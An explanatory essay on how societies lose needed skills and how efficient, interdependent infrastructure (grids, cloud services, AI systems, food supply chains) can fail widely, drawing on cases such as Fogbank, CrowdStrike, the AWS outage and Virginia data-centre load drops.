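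New Jersey still had employees who knew COBOL and were keeping the system running, according to WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*. Government Technology's *As Unemployment Claims Spike New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders* reports that weekly claims in the state rose from about 9,000 to 206,000 in two weeks, and a modern system might have struggled too. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) finds that claimants in states that used COBOL waited longer for their money, and that card spending there fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to states with newer systems. These findings measure the effect of old software and can't show how much of the delay came from a shortage of programmers. COBOL skills had become scarce in New Jersey, leaving the state with enough people for an ordinary week but too few for a crisis.

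### The warhead material that nobody could make

In its nuclear weapons programme, the United States came closer to forgetting work it still needed. RAND mentions an unnamed component from the 1970s and 1980s that scientists could not reproduce when they tried to restart production. The best-known case of this kind is a secret material code-named Fogbank. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989 for several warheads, including the submarine-carried W76. When the government decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make the material, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The agency built a new plant and spent tens of millions of dollars solving the problem.

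Missing records and staff were only part of the problem. According to a 2009 account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, engineers reconstructed the old process and followed it, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the original raw material had contained an impurity essential to the finished material, and that modern purification removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known this, so they could not have written it down or told an apprentice. Their process worked only as long as the raw material stayed the same.

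Two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a country could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said that physics and computer models left a great deal to judgement, which people acquired over years of designing and testing bombs alongside older colleagues. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with that judgement would retire and nobody would replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American design, yet both countries still needed years of work to build their own bombs.

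They did not think such a loss would be permanent. A country that started again would know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, and it would have better computers. But it would have to repeat much of the original invention. Fogbank supports this view, because the knowledge was lost and a wealthy government then recovered it within about a decade of starting to try, while the existing warheads remained in service.

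### Tasmania

In a 2004 paper, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich suggested that a society can lose skills simply because it has too few people. His example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia some ten thousand years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older layers but not in layers from the last few thousand years, and Europeans who arrived later described a much simpler set of tools than the one used on the mainland.

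In Henrich's model, each new generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, by an amount α that is larger for difficult skills. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so an occasional learner does better than the person they copied. The more learners there are, the more likely this becomes. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

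so the group keeps its skill only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, about 600 learners are enough. If it is nine times β, the group needs about 4,500. A group that shrinks therefore loses its hardest skills first and keeps the easy ones.

Critics have attacked both the model and the example. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment and the risks of finding food there than on the size of the group. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and other relatives, whereas the model assumes they seek out the best expert in the whole population. They also disputed that the archaeological record shows the link with population size that Henrich's theory predicts. Giving up fish may have been sensible if other food was easier to get. Henrich and his colleagues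 have defended the theory, which remains disputed. In any case, Tasmanians lived on the island with the simpler tools for thousands of years, until British colonisation devastated their society.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that societies forget things they need. The model is more useful for thinking about small professions. A country of fifty million people may have only two hundred who can restart its power grid, and in the model the risk of losing that skill depends on the size of the smaller group. Modern trades also have manuals, simulators and video, which make copying more accurate and so reduce the number of learners needed to preserve a skill. But as Fogbank showed, instructions can be incomplete without anyone knowing.

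### Are employers still hiring beginners?

If AI is starting to prevent professions from bringing in their next generation, the effect should appear in the hiring of young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then divided the ranking into fifths.

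After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them more often than others. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rose where they mostly use it for help with their own work.

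Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, so it competes with new graduates but helps experienced workers. If so, employers are cutting the jobs in which beginners used to turn textbook knowledge into tacit knowledge.

The authors stress that they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. The gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks to 9 when they account for how many people in an occupation have degrees. Exposed occupations had boomed early in the pandemic, and part of the later decline only reversed that boom, though employment then kept falling for more than three years. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

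Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work rather than AI for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise when everyone works from home, and they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers have less reason to hire them. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so it is easy to mistake one cause for the other. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

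The timing gives the remote-work explanation some support, since junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask also favours remote work and finds no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that accounting for remote work narrows the gap in their data only from 18 points to 15, and that the gap also appears in jobs people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They conclude that the two teams disagree because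 they use different data. It is not yet known how much of the decline is due to AI.

Either cause would leave a profession with fewer successors. Employers can counter the effects of remote work by managing beginners better or bringing them into the office, but any effect of AI would probably grow as AI improves.

Neither study shows that the occupations a society needs for survival are running out of recruits. Software developers are near the top of both exposure rankings, while electricians and construction labourers are near the bottom, and young people's employment has grown in the less exposed jobs. A shortage of recruits is more plausible in essential screen-based work, such as dispatching electricity or maintaining the software behind public benefits, but the payroll study does not report on such jobs separately.

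### Which lost skills matter

The loss of most skills does no harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of cursive handwriting, which typing has replaced, and manual gear-changing, which automatic gearboxes have made unnecessary. They add that keeping up useless skills takes time away from learning useful ones. For thousands of years, specialisation has made each person less self-sufficient, while societies as a whole have become more capable.

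This objection is right about most skills, but it assumes we can tell which ones are obsolete. COBOL looked obsolete to the people who designed programming courses while governments still used it to pay benefits. A skill also looks most useless when the machine that replaced it is most reliable, as the accountants found. A better test is to ask what would happen without the machine.

Losing a skill is dangerous when the function it serves is essential, a realistic failure could take away the machine that now performs it, and relearning the work takes longer than stocks last. Every profession has a reason to call itself essential, so RAND suggests starting from a list of 55 National Critical Functions drawn up by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Stocks include anything that keeps the function going in the meantime, such as a water tank or help from the next town. Relearning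 includes finding a teacher and getting the old equipment to work.

The last two conditions are about time, so a formula can combine them. Suppose stocks last S days, someone repairs the machine after D days, and people need R days to relearn the work. The service fails when the stocks run out and returns when the repair or the relearning is finished, whichever comes first, so the number of days without it is the smaller of D and R, minus S, or zero if that is negative. The imaginary waterworks has a one-day tank, an eight-day repair and two weeks of relearning, which leaves the town without water for seven days. It would still be seven days if relearning took two years, because the repair would come first. Lost skills therefore matter most in long failures. In short ones, a second tank may do more good than a training course.

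By this test, none of the documented cases endangered a whole society. Fixed-asset accounting took about two years to relearn, but only one firm had lost it, and the loss didn't threaten anyone's basic needs. COBOL supported an essential function, but some people still knew it. Fogbank took years to recover, but the existing warheads lasted longer than that. These cases show that capable organisations can lose knowledge they still need without noticing, and can recover it with time and outside help.

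If every region depended on AI, there might be no outside help, because they would all have lost the same skill. For food, accounting or weapons, people may have weeks or years to relearn it, but for electricity they would have almost no time, because grids store so little of it.

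## Why can more efficient infrastructure fail more widely?

The Finnish accountants could call in outside consultants, and a town without water can borrow tankers from its neighbours. Such help is available only if the failure has not hit everyone at once, and the cheapest way to run a service can remove that protection.

Suppose each waterworks in the imaginary forty towns starts with its own control system, which breaks down in 1% of years, independently of the others. The region can expect a breakdown about every two and a half years, usually in one town, and the other towns can send help. Then all forty switch to a single supplier whose system is just as reliable. Each town still loses its controller in 1% of years, so managers see no change in their local records, but all forty towns now lose it together, about once a century. The shared system may well be better than the ones it replaced,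 since a large supplier can afford better engineers. If it fails a tenth as often, every town gains on average, but the region has exchanged frequent local breakdowns for a regional disaster about once in a thousand years.

### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a civilisation's systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He extends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim suggests that a civilisation could draw only white and grey balls and still collapse, because its technologies accumulate and come to depend on one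 another.

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, new technology keeps raising efficiency at the expense of resilience.
- People keep finding uses for whatever economic growth produces. If society became so rich that it had resources left over, it could easily afford spare capacity everywhere.
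- Weak points remain hard to find. If engineers could foresee most failures, they could guard against each one separately, which is cheaper than preparing for anything. Manheim considers this assumption particularly critical.

According to Manheim, fragile systems would bring about a collapse only if society also had no simpler alternatives to return to, failures were rare enough for people to build far beyond what they could maintain or replace, and one failure either set off others or struck many places at once.

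Returning to an older system is difficult because firms scrap old equipment and the workers who knew the old methods leave. Old programs often don't run on new operating systems, nor old operating systems on new hardware. Companies also share suppliers without knowing it. Carmakers bought metallic paint from various suppliers, and discovered after the 2011 tsunami that those suppliers all got their pigment from a single factory in Japan. Rival products can have the same weakness. The Spectre security flaw affected every processor that used a common technique of running instructions before it was clear whether they were needed, whoever had made it.

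Manheim's economic argument is that a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others. Suppose a software company is worth $1 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that would bankrupt it and cost everyone else $20 billion. The company's expected loss is $10 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on prevention. The same spending would be worthwhile for society, whose expected loss is over $200 million a year. Laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause would narrow this gap, but a bankrupt company can't pay.

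He also argues that moderate spending on reliability can make matters worse, because it makes failures rarer without ending them, and people build more on top of a system before it next fails. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators, who get the least practice on the most reliable machines.

Manheim supports the hypothesis with theory and examples, but he does not measure whether societies have become more fragile, and he thinks the danger is probably not yet critical. "Almost certain" is a weaker claim than it sounds when the period has no end, because even a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. A decade without disaster could not refute the hypothesis, since it sets no date. Of his claims, the one that can guide decisions now is that new systems tend to be more efficient and less resilient than those they replace.

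He therefore wants governments and funders to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience, to consider how the failure of each new technology would affect the wider system, and to look for hidden weak points and fix those that are cheap to fix. Effective global governance and restrictions on technological development would plausibly also help. Bostrom's proposed preventive policing would not, because a fragile system can fail without anyone intending harm.

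### Twenty inputs and their backups

Manheim starts from a very basic model, a system that stops if any one of its parts stops. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the parts are multiplied together. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose a waterworks needs 20 inputs, including electricity, chlorine, a data connection and a software licence, and each independently fails in 1% of years. The chance of a year without any failure is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so the plant stops in about 18% of years. With 40 inputs, it would stop in about 33%. The plant is much less reliable than any of its inputs, even though each one looks very reliable to the person who buys it.

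If each input has an independent backup that also fails in 1% of years, an input and its backup both fail in one year out of 10,000, and the plant stops in about 0.2% of years. That large improvement depends on the backups failing independently. If a tenth of each input's failures also strike its backup, perhaps because the two data cables run through the same trench, the plant stops in about 2% of years, ten times more often. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from shared failures, so a third data cable in the same trench would hardly reduce it.

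Backups protect a system best when they differ from what they replace. Manheim contrasts technology with ecosystems, where several species can fill the same role, so the role can still be filled if one is lost. Engineers often back up a machine with a nearly identical one. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first. Good software design also merges pieces of code that do the same job, which leaves fewer mistakes, but each one that remains affects everything that uses the code. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier framework for global crises, in which the growing scale of human activity, denser connections and declining diversity all favour crises that hit several systems together.

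The basic model exaggerates the danger in one way, because it leaves out stored supplies. A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine can keep running through a week without deliveries. The model also leaves out cascades, because its parts fail separately.

### Networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each network consists of many points, or nodes, joined by random links. Each node has one partner in the other network, and the two depend on each other.

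The researchers remove some nodes at random, and their partners in the other network stop working too. Some surviving nodes then lose their links to the main connected part of their own network. The model counts these as failed, so their partners also fail. This cuts off more nodes in the other network, and the failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

A single random network keeps a large connected core as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link each. Two networks that depend on each other need an average of about 2.45 links. If nodes start with four links on average, a single network loses its core only after about 75% of its nodes fail, while the pair collapses after about 39% fail. The pair also collapses suddenly. According to the paper's formulas, about 31% of its nodes still work just before the collapse and practically none just after, so an operator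 watching the damage grow gradually would get no proportionate warning.

Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, usually help a single network withstand random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that they offer much less protection when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network can depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and it fails when that node is cut off.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, cites Italy's 2003 blackout as a real case. The loss of power disrupted communications, which in turn made the power failure worse. But *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) applied a related model to data on Italy's actual networks and found the system robust to total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable.

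Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, object that in models like Buldyrev's, the links between the two networks only pass on failures. In a real grid, these links also carry information. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. A control centre that receives data on the overload may be able to cut supply or demand in time to prevent another failure.

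To test this, they knocked out 5% of the nodes at random in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid, and varied how many of the grid's nodes were connected to a control centre. They tried three designs. In the first, the communication equipment had dependable batteries that kept it working without mains power. In the second, the equipment was more likely to fail as its area lost more power. In both, each added connection helped more of the grid survive. In the third, a power node shut down as soon as its communication node failed, and each added connection meant that less of the grid survived.

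Korkali and colleagues regard that harmful design as unrealistic because industry standards aim to prevent it, but it is almost exactly what dependence means. Power stations benefit from having a controller, but a station that can't keep running when it loses contact with its controller is also exposed to the controller's failures. Connecting AI to a grid could make the grid sturdier or more fragile, depending on whether its operators can still run it when the AI is off. The simulations assume that the control centre makes the best response to the information it has, so they don't show what would happen if the controller were mistaken or an attacker had taken it over.

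### AI and the grid it runs on

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) apply this concern to AI in the United States in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. AI also needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so the dependence runs both ways, as in Buldyrev's pair of networks.

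They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that these utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think the stakes are higher now. A faulty AI model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud warning, while one in a utility's control system could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

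Concentration is another worry. A handful of companies provide much of the world's cloud computing (storage and processing that other firms rent over the internet), and a handful account for the huge investment in AI. These markets overlap. According to Logistics Viewpoints' *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), AI developers train and run their models mainly in data centres that large cloud platforms operate, on chips from a small group of suppliers. A water company that bought its data storage from one firm and its AI from another, thinking this spread the risk, could still lose both if a single data centre failed.

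It is hard to say how far this has gone. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that early adopters are moving AI from advisory roles into the control loop, the part of a system that acts directly on physical equipment, but he does not say how many. He runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Pendleton and colleagues may be right about the direction, but "becoming essential" does not measure how many power or water companies would have to stop if their AI did. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, concedes that nobody understands well how far a failure in today's digital infrastructure could spread or how much damage it could do.

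### A faulty file and a lost address

A recent failure of ordinary software gives some idea of how widely a single fault can spread. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon program, which watches for attacks. The file was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. That was less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

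CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February, the company added a new kind of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Testers missed the mismatch because every rule they tried had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new file was the first to require a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, and because it runs deep inside Windows, it crashed the whole computer. An automatic checker had passed the file because it, too, was designed for 21 values. Falcon uses AI to detect attacks, but the faulty file was not part of the AI.

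CrowdStrike did not previously release files of this kind in stages. It now sends them to a small group of machines first and waits before sending them to more. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, and the fault had been caught there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Withdrawing the file after just over an hour did not revive the computers that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number were back online by 24 July. By 29 July, ten days after the mistake, the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

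*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%) by scanning their computer services from outside. It reports that 58% of services recovered within six hours and about 8% were down for more than 48 hours. The scans show a common-mode failure across hundreds of hospitals, but they can't show how many patients were harmed.

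The October 2025 failure at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began in its automation. Many AWS services rely on a database called DynamoDB, which programs find by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's equivalent of a phone book. InfoQ (2025) reports that a hidden defect in the automatic system that manages those addresses left programs in AWS's busiest region, Northern Virginia, unable to find the database. Amazon's systems for starting new virtual computers also failed.

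The disruption began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The database errors that set it off ended after just under three hours. Nearly three hours later, connection errors began in the equipment that distributes traffic between servers, and they continued until the afternoon of 20 October. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, roughly five times as long as the database errors. The services affected included Amazon's video and music streaming and the messaging app Signal, which was crippled for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

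IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet*, by a cybersecurity researcher, describes such failures as part of a longer trend. The internet's designers expected parts of it to fail, so they spread essential jobs across many organisations. Over the past decade, companies have moved four of those jobs (looking up addresses, checking who is logging in, handling email and blocking attacks) to a small number of global providers. Industry data suggest that outages may be becoming less frequent but much more expensive. If so, these services have become both more reliable and more fragile, although outages would also cost more simply because companies now do more of their business online.

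Neither failure came close to a collapse. Engineers knew what normal operation looked like, found the fault and restored the old state, and the services people need to stay alive largely kept running. Similar failures could affect AI services, which run in the same kinds of data centre, and a supplier that updates a model for all its customers at once takes the same risk as CrowdStrike did. But AI faults may be harder to notice. The CrowdStrike fault was obvious because it left eight million screens blank, whereas an AI controller that adds slightly too much or too little of a chemical to water may go on doing so for weeks. Lee warns that many industrial operators already lack the records they would need to find out why something failed, and that AI will make this worse.

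### Data centres that left the grid

AI can also disturb the electricity supply through the demand of its data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line, according to Power Magazine. The fault was permanent, so automatic attempts to switch the line back on could only cause further dips in voltage. Data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power. Bauer (2025), in slides for power engineers, describes the data centres' protection as "3 strikes you're out", meaning that the equipment disconnects from the grid after repeated disturbances.

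The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, according to NS Energy's summary of findings by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. That is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. When demand drops suddenly, frequency rises because generators are producing more power than customers are using, and voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of so many customers.

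Each data centre had protected itself sensibly, but it was dangerous for all of them to do so in response to the same fault. This is close to Manheim's economic argument, since the owner of a data centre pays for damaged computers but not for a disturbed grid.

It happened again in February 2025, on about the same scale. A much larger transfer followed at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when a fault on another 230-kilovolt line caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to switch to backup power, according to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Wharton works for PJM, which operates the grid in this part of the United States and had never experienced a larger transfer. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts it at roughly 3,000 megawatts, which is still at least twice the size of the earlier transfers.

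The grid withstood the disturbance, even though it was much larger than the earlier ones. PJM's control centre quickly told power stations to reduce their output, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM reports that the imbalance was back within its limit after nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30. The event is evidence of resilience as well as fragility, because the grid had well-practised operators and power stations they could turn down.

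The events also suggest that AI and the grid are less dependent on each other than a simple model of mutual dependence implies. The data centres had their own supply, so a brief fault did not have to shut them down. Korkali's connections also did more good than harm in some designs, including one with good batteries. But backup power lasts only as long as its fuel, so it gives little protection against a blackout of several weeks.

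### When a supplier stops

A supplier may also withdraw an AI service that still works. Lee expects a "correction" in the AI market at some point and asks what would happen to a plant if an AI application or its data became unavailable overnight. After their outages, CrowdStrike and Amazon had every reason to restore their services, and did so within days. But if a supplier goes bankrupt, there may be nobody to restore the service, and the work then stops until the customer finds another supplier or people relearn how to do it.

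Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (2026) points out that the decision may lie with people the customer has no contract with, such as the supplier's lenders and investors. It also reports that AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays are available in around half of England's National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, and that 86% of British financial firms in a survey by regulators said they used AI.

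Both figures measure use, not dependence. If the X-ray tool disappeared, radiologists could still read the images, but patients would probably wait longer. The loss would be worse if a hospital had cut radiologist jobs because the tool saved time. A bank that lost its AI fraud detection might have to return to older methods and would presumably miss more fraud.

Governments have started to treat AI as a supply they could lose. Logistics Viewpoints reports that in early 2026 Anthropic challenged a US Defense Department assessment suggesting that parts of the technology behind AI could pose supply-chain risks. The dispute was about risk and did not involve a developer cutting off its users. Pendleton and colleagues mention that prominent AI companies have called for slower development of their most advanced models. Customers can keep using the current model while a company pauses work on the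 next one, unless the company also switches the current model off or restricts access to it.

How much customers lose when an AI supplier fails depends on how easily a rival can replace it. Language models from different companies can do many of the same tasks, so an office might change supplier within days. Replacing the model in a control system that engineers have tuned and tested around it would take longer. In a general market crash, several suppliers could fail together, leaving all their customers looking for replacements at the same time.

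### Systems that expect failure

Automation prevents failures as well as causing them, but the failures it prevents are seldom reported. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists new threats from AI in critical infrastructure but also possible benefits, including more capable systems and better tools for detecting and responding to cyberattacks. A utility that refused AI to avoid dependence might therefore suffer more successful attacks.

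Efficiency does not always reduce robustness. Manheim concedes that modern computer networks are not fragile in the way he describes, and that distributed fault-tolerant computing, in which many computers share the work and take over from one another, arguably improves both efficiency and robustness. Suppose a service needs 20 working computers, and each is out of order 1% of the time. If the owner bought a dedicated spare for each one, making 40 in all, the service would still have too few working computers about 0.2% of the time. If any computer could do any other's work, three shared spares, making 23 in all, would bring this below 0.01% and cost far less.

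This calculation again assumes independent failures. Machines can easily replace one another when they all run the same software, but then a single bad update can stop all 23. The cheapest protection against ordinary breakdowns therefore tends to increase the risk of a common-mode failure. Releasing updates in stages reduces this risk at little cost, because machines still running the old version can take over if the new one crashes. Staged releases don't protect against a mistake that has been in every version from the start, or against the failure of a shared building or power line.

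In reply to the example of computer networks, Manheim says that engineers design them to tolerate the faults they expect, then keep only as many backups as those faults require. Unexpected faults can still make the networks fail. He compares this with ecosystems, whose resilience nobody planned.

The Virginia events suggest that his third assumption, that weak points stay hard to find, may be stricter than his argument needs, because a weak point can keep growing even after engineers understand it. Engineers found this one in 2024. NERC investigated and warned in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that such loads were growing rapidly. In 2025, Bauer's slides still listed as open questions whether large electricity users should have to register with NERC and whether its standards needed to change. In 2026, the same kind of failure happened again at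 more than twice the size. The chairman of PJM's operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

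## Could people be fed if the automated food system stopped?

A power grid can fail within seconds, but a country does not run out of food that quickly. It has grain in silos, packaged food in warehouses and tins in kitchen cupboards. While these last, people can repair the system or find a way to work without it. How long they have depends on what failed and where the food was when it did.

The UK produces food worth about 60% of the value of what it consumes, according to *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The figure was 65% a year earlier, but Farmers Weekly's *UK food self-sufficiency falls as import costs rise* reports that most of the fall came from prices and that output hardly changed. Shops keep little or no stock on site and rely on constant "just-in-time" deliveries, though manufacturers and cold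 stores hold some stock. In a 2025 government survey, 66% of people said they had about three days' worth of non-perishable food at home that needed no cooking.

### From the field to the shop

Manheim illustrates his fragile world hypothesis by comparing an old farm with a modern one. The old farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work. But the farm depended on few things, some of them had substitutes, and a problem on one farm often didn't affect the next, so farmers could borrow from their neighbours. The modern farm needs satellites, computer chips, the factories that make the chips, an internet connection, and remote servers that use machine learning to analyse images of its fields. Many of these can fail for every farm at once.

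If the servers go down, Manheim writes, a maize farmer may not know where to water, or may lose control of the irrigation. A dairy farmer who keeps ordering records with an online service may no longer know what supplies the farm has or needs, and may end up unable to feed the cows. Manheim does not show that this has happened to any farm, and a dairy farmer can check how much feed is left by looking in the barn. Older ways of farming also had a serious weakness. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that before modern machinery and fertiliser, yields were low and farming took the labour of most of the population.

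Producing bread and milk involves most of the automated stages of the food system. On large arable farms, tractors steer themselves by satellite to within a few centimetres. If the signal fails, the driver can steer by eye, which wastes some seed and fuel where the passes overlap, or wait a few days for the signal to return. A fault in the tractor's own computers is harder to deal with, because the machine may not start and the farmer may need the dealer's software to repair it.

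British bread depends little on irrigation because the wheat is mostly watered by rain. English farmers mainly irrigate vegetables such as potatoes, onions and carrots, according to the *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* from Defra, the ministry responsible for food supply. If an irrigation controller fails, somebody can usually open the valves and start the pump by hand. If nobody could, the effects might resemble those of the 2022 drought, when low rivers forced many farmers to stop taking water. Potato and onion yields fell, but the country had no lasting food shortage. In a drier country, a crop might not survive a few weeks without water.

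Dairy farmers have much less time, because most cows need milking twice a day and can fall ill if nobody does it. On some farms, a robot milks each cow when she walks up to it. If one person can milk eight cows an hour by hand, milking 200 cows twice a day would take 50 hours of work, which is far too much for a farm with three workers. An ordinary milking machine run off a generator is a more realistic fallback, because it needs no software. Someone then has to chill the milk and collect it within a few days, or the farmer has to pour it away.

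About half of the food eaten in the UK goes through the cold chain, a network of refrigerated warehouses and vehicles. The National Audit Office lists cyberattacks on the chain's temperature controls and logistics systems among the main risks. Staff may be able to run the refrigeration by hand, and a full, well-insulated store warms up slowly. Finding the food may be harder, because in a highly automated warehouse the software may hold the only record of where each pallet is.

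Software also forecasts each shop's sales, places its orders and plans the lorries' routes. *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025), a report for the National Preparedness Commission, found that 131 distribution centres supply Britain's 12,284 supermarkets, according to e-mc2.gr's *UK must stockpile food in readiness for climate shocks or war, expert warns*. That is about 94 shops per centre. If each shop ordered 1,000 products a day, clerks at each centre would have to process about 94,000 items daily by telephone and on paper. Sending every shop a fixed load of bread, milk and tins would take far less work and still feed people. Drivers can find their way without route-planning software. Shops can take cash if the card terminals fail, although many customers carry little of it.

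At most stages, people could carry on without the software, though at lower quality. The most likely exceptions are robotic milking and the distribution centre, where the remaining staff could not handle the usual volume by hand. It is harder to say how much of this software is AI. The National Audit Office's chart of risks to food supply includes cyberattacks but not a failure of AI. This may be because AI is not yet essential to feeding Britain, or because nobody has looked closely enough. The government's database of critical infrastructure contains no food sites, though Defra has begun work on adding some.

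### Attacks on food companies, and a solar storm

A criminal attack has already tested some of these fallbacks. On 30 May 2021, JBS, the world's largest meat company, discovered that it had been hit by ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays. JBS stopped work at plants in North America and Australia, including those that process about a fifth of US beef. Nearly all the plants were running again within four days. The company paid an $11 million ransom and said it had lost less than one day's production, because it could make up for much of the stoppage afterwards.

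The strongest solar storm in two decades disturbed satellite signals on 10 and 11 May 2024, when farmers in the American Midwest were planting maize. Guidance systems drifted or cut out for hours, and many farmers parked their tractors until the signal came back. They could have steered by hand, but crooked rows cause trouble later in the season, when other machines follow the path the planter recorded. They lost parts of a weekend in a planting season that lasts several weeks.

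Attacks on distributors have caused longer disruptions. United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and thousands of other North American shops, found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and took systems offline. Staff filled some orders by hand, but some shops still had empty shelves. The company needed about three weeks to restore its main ordering systems, and later estimated that it had lost $350 million to $400 million in sales.

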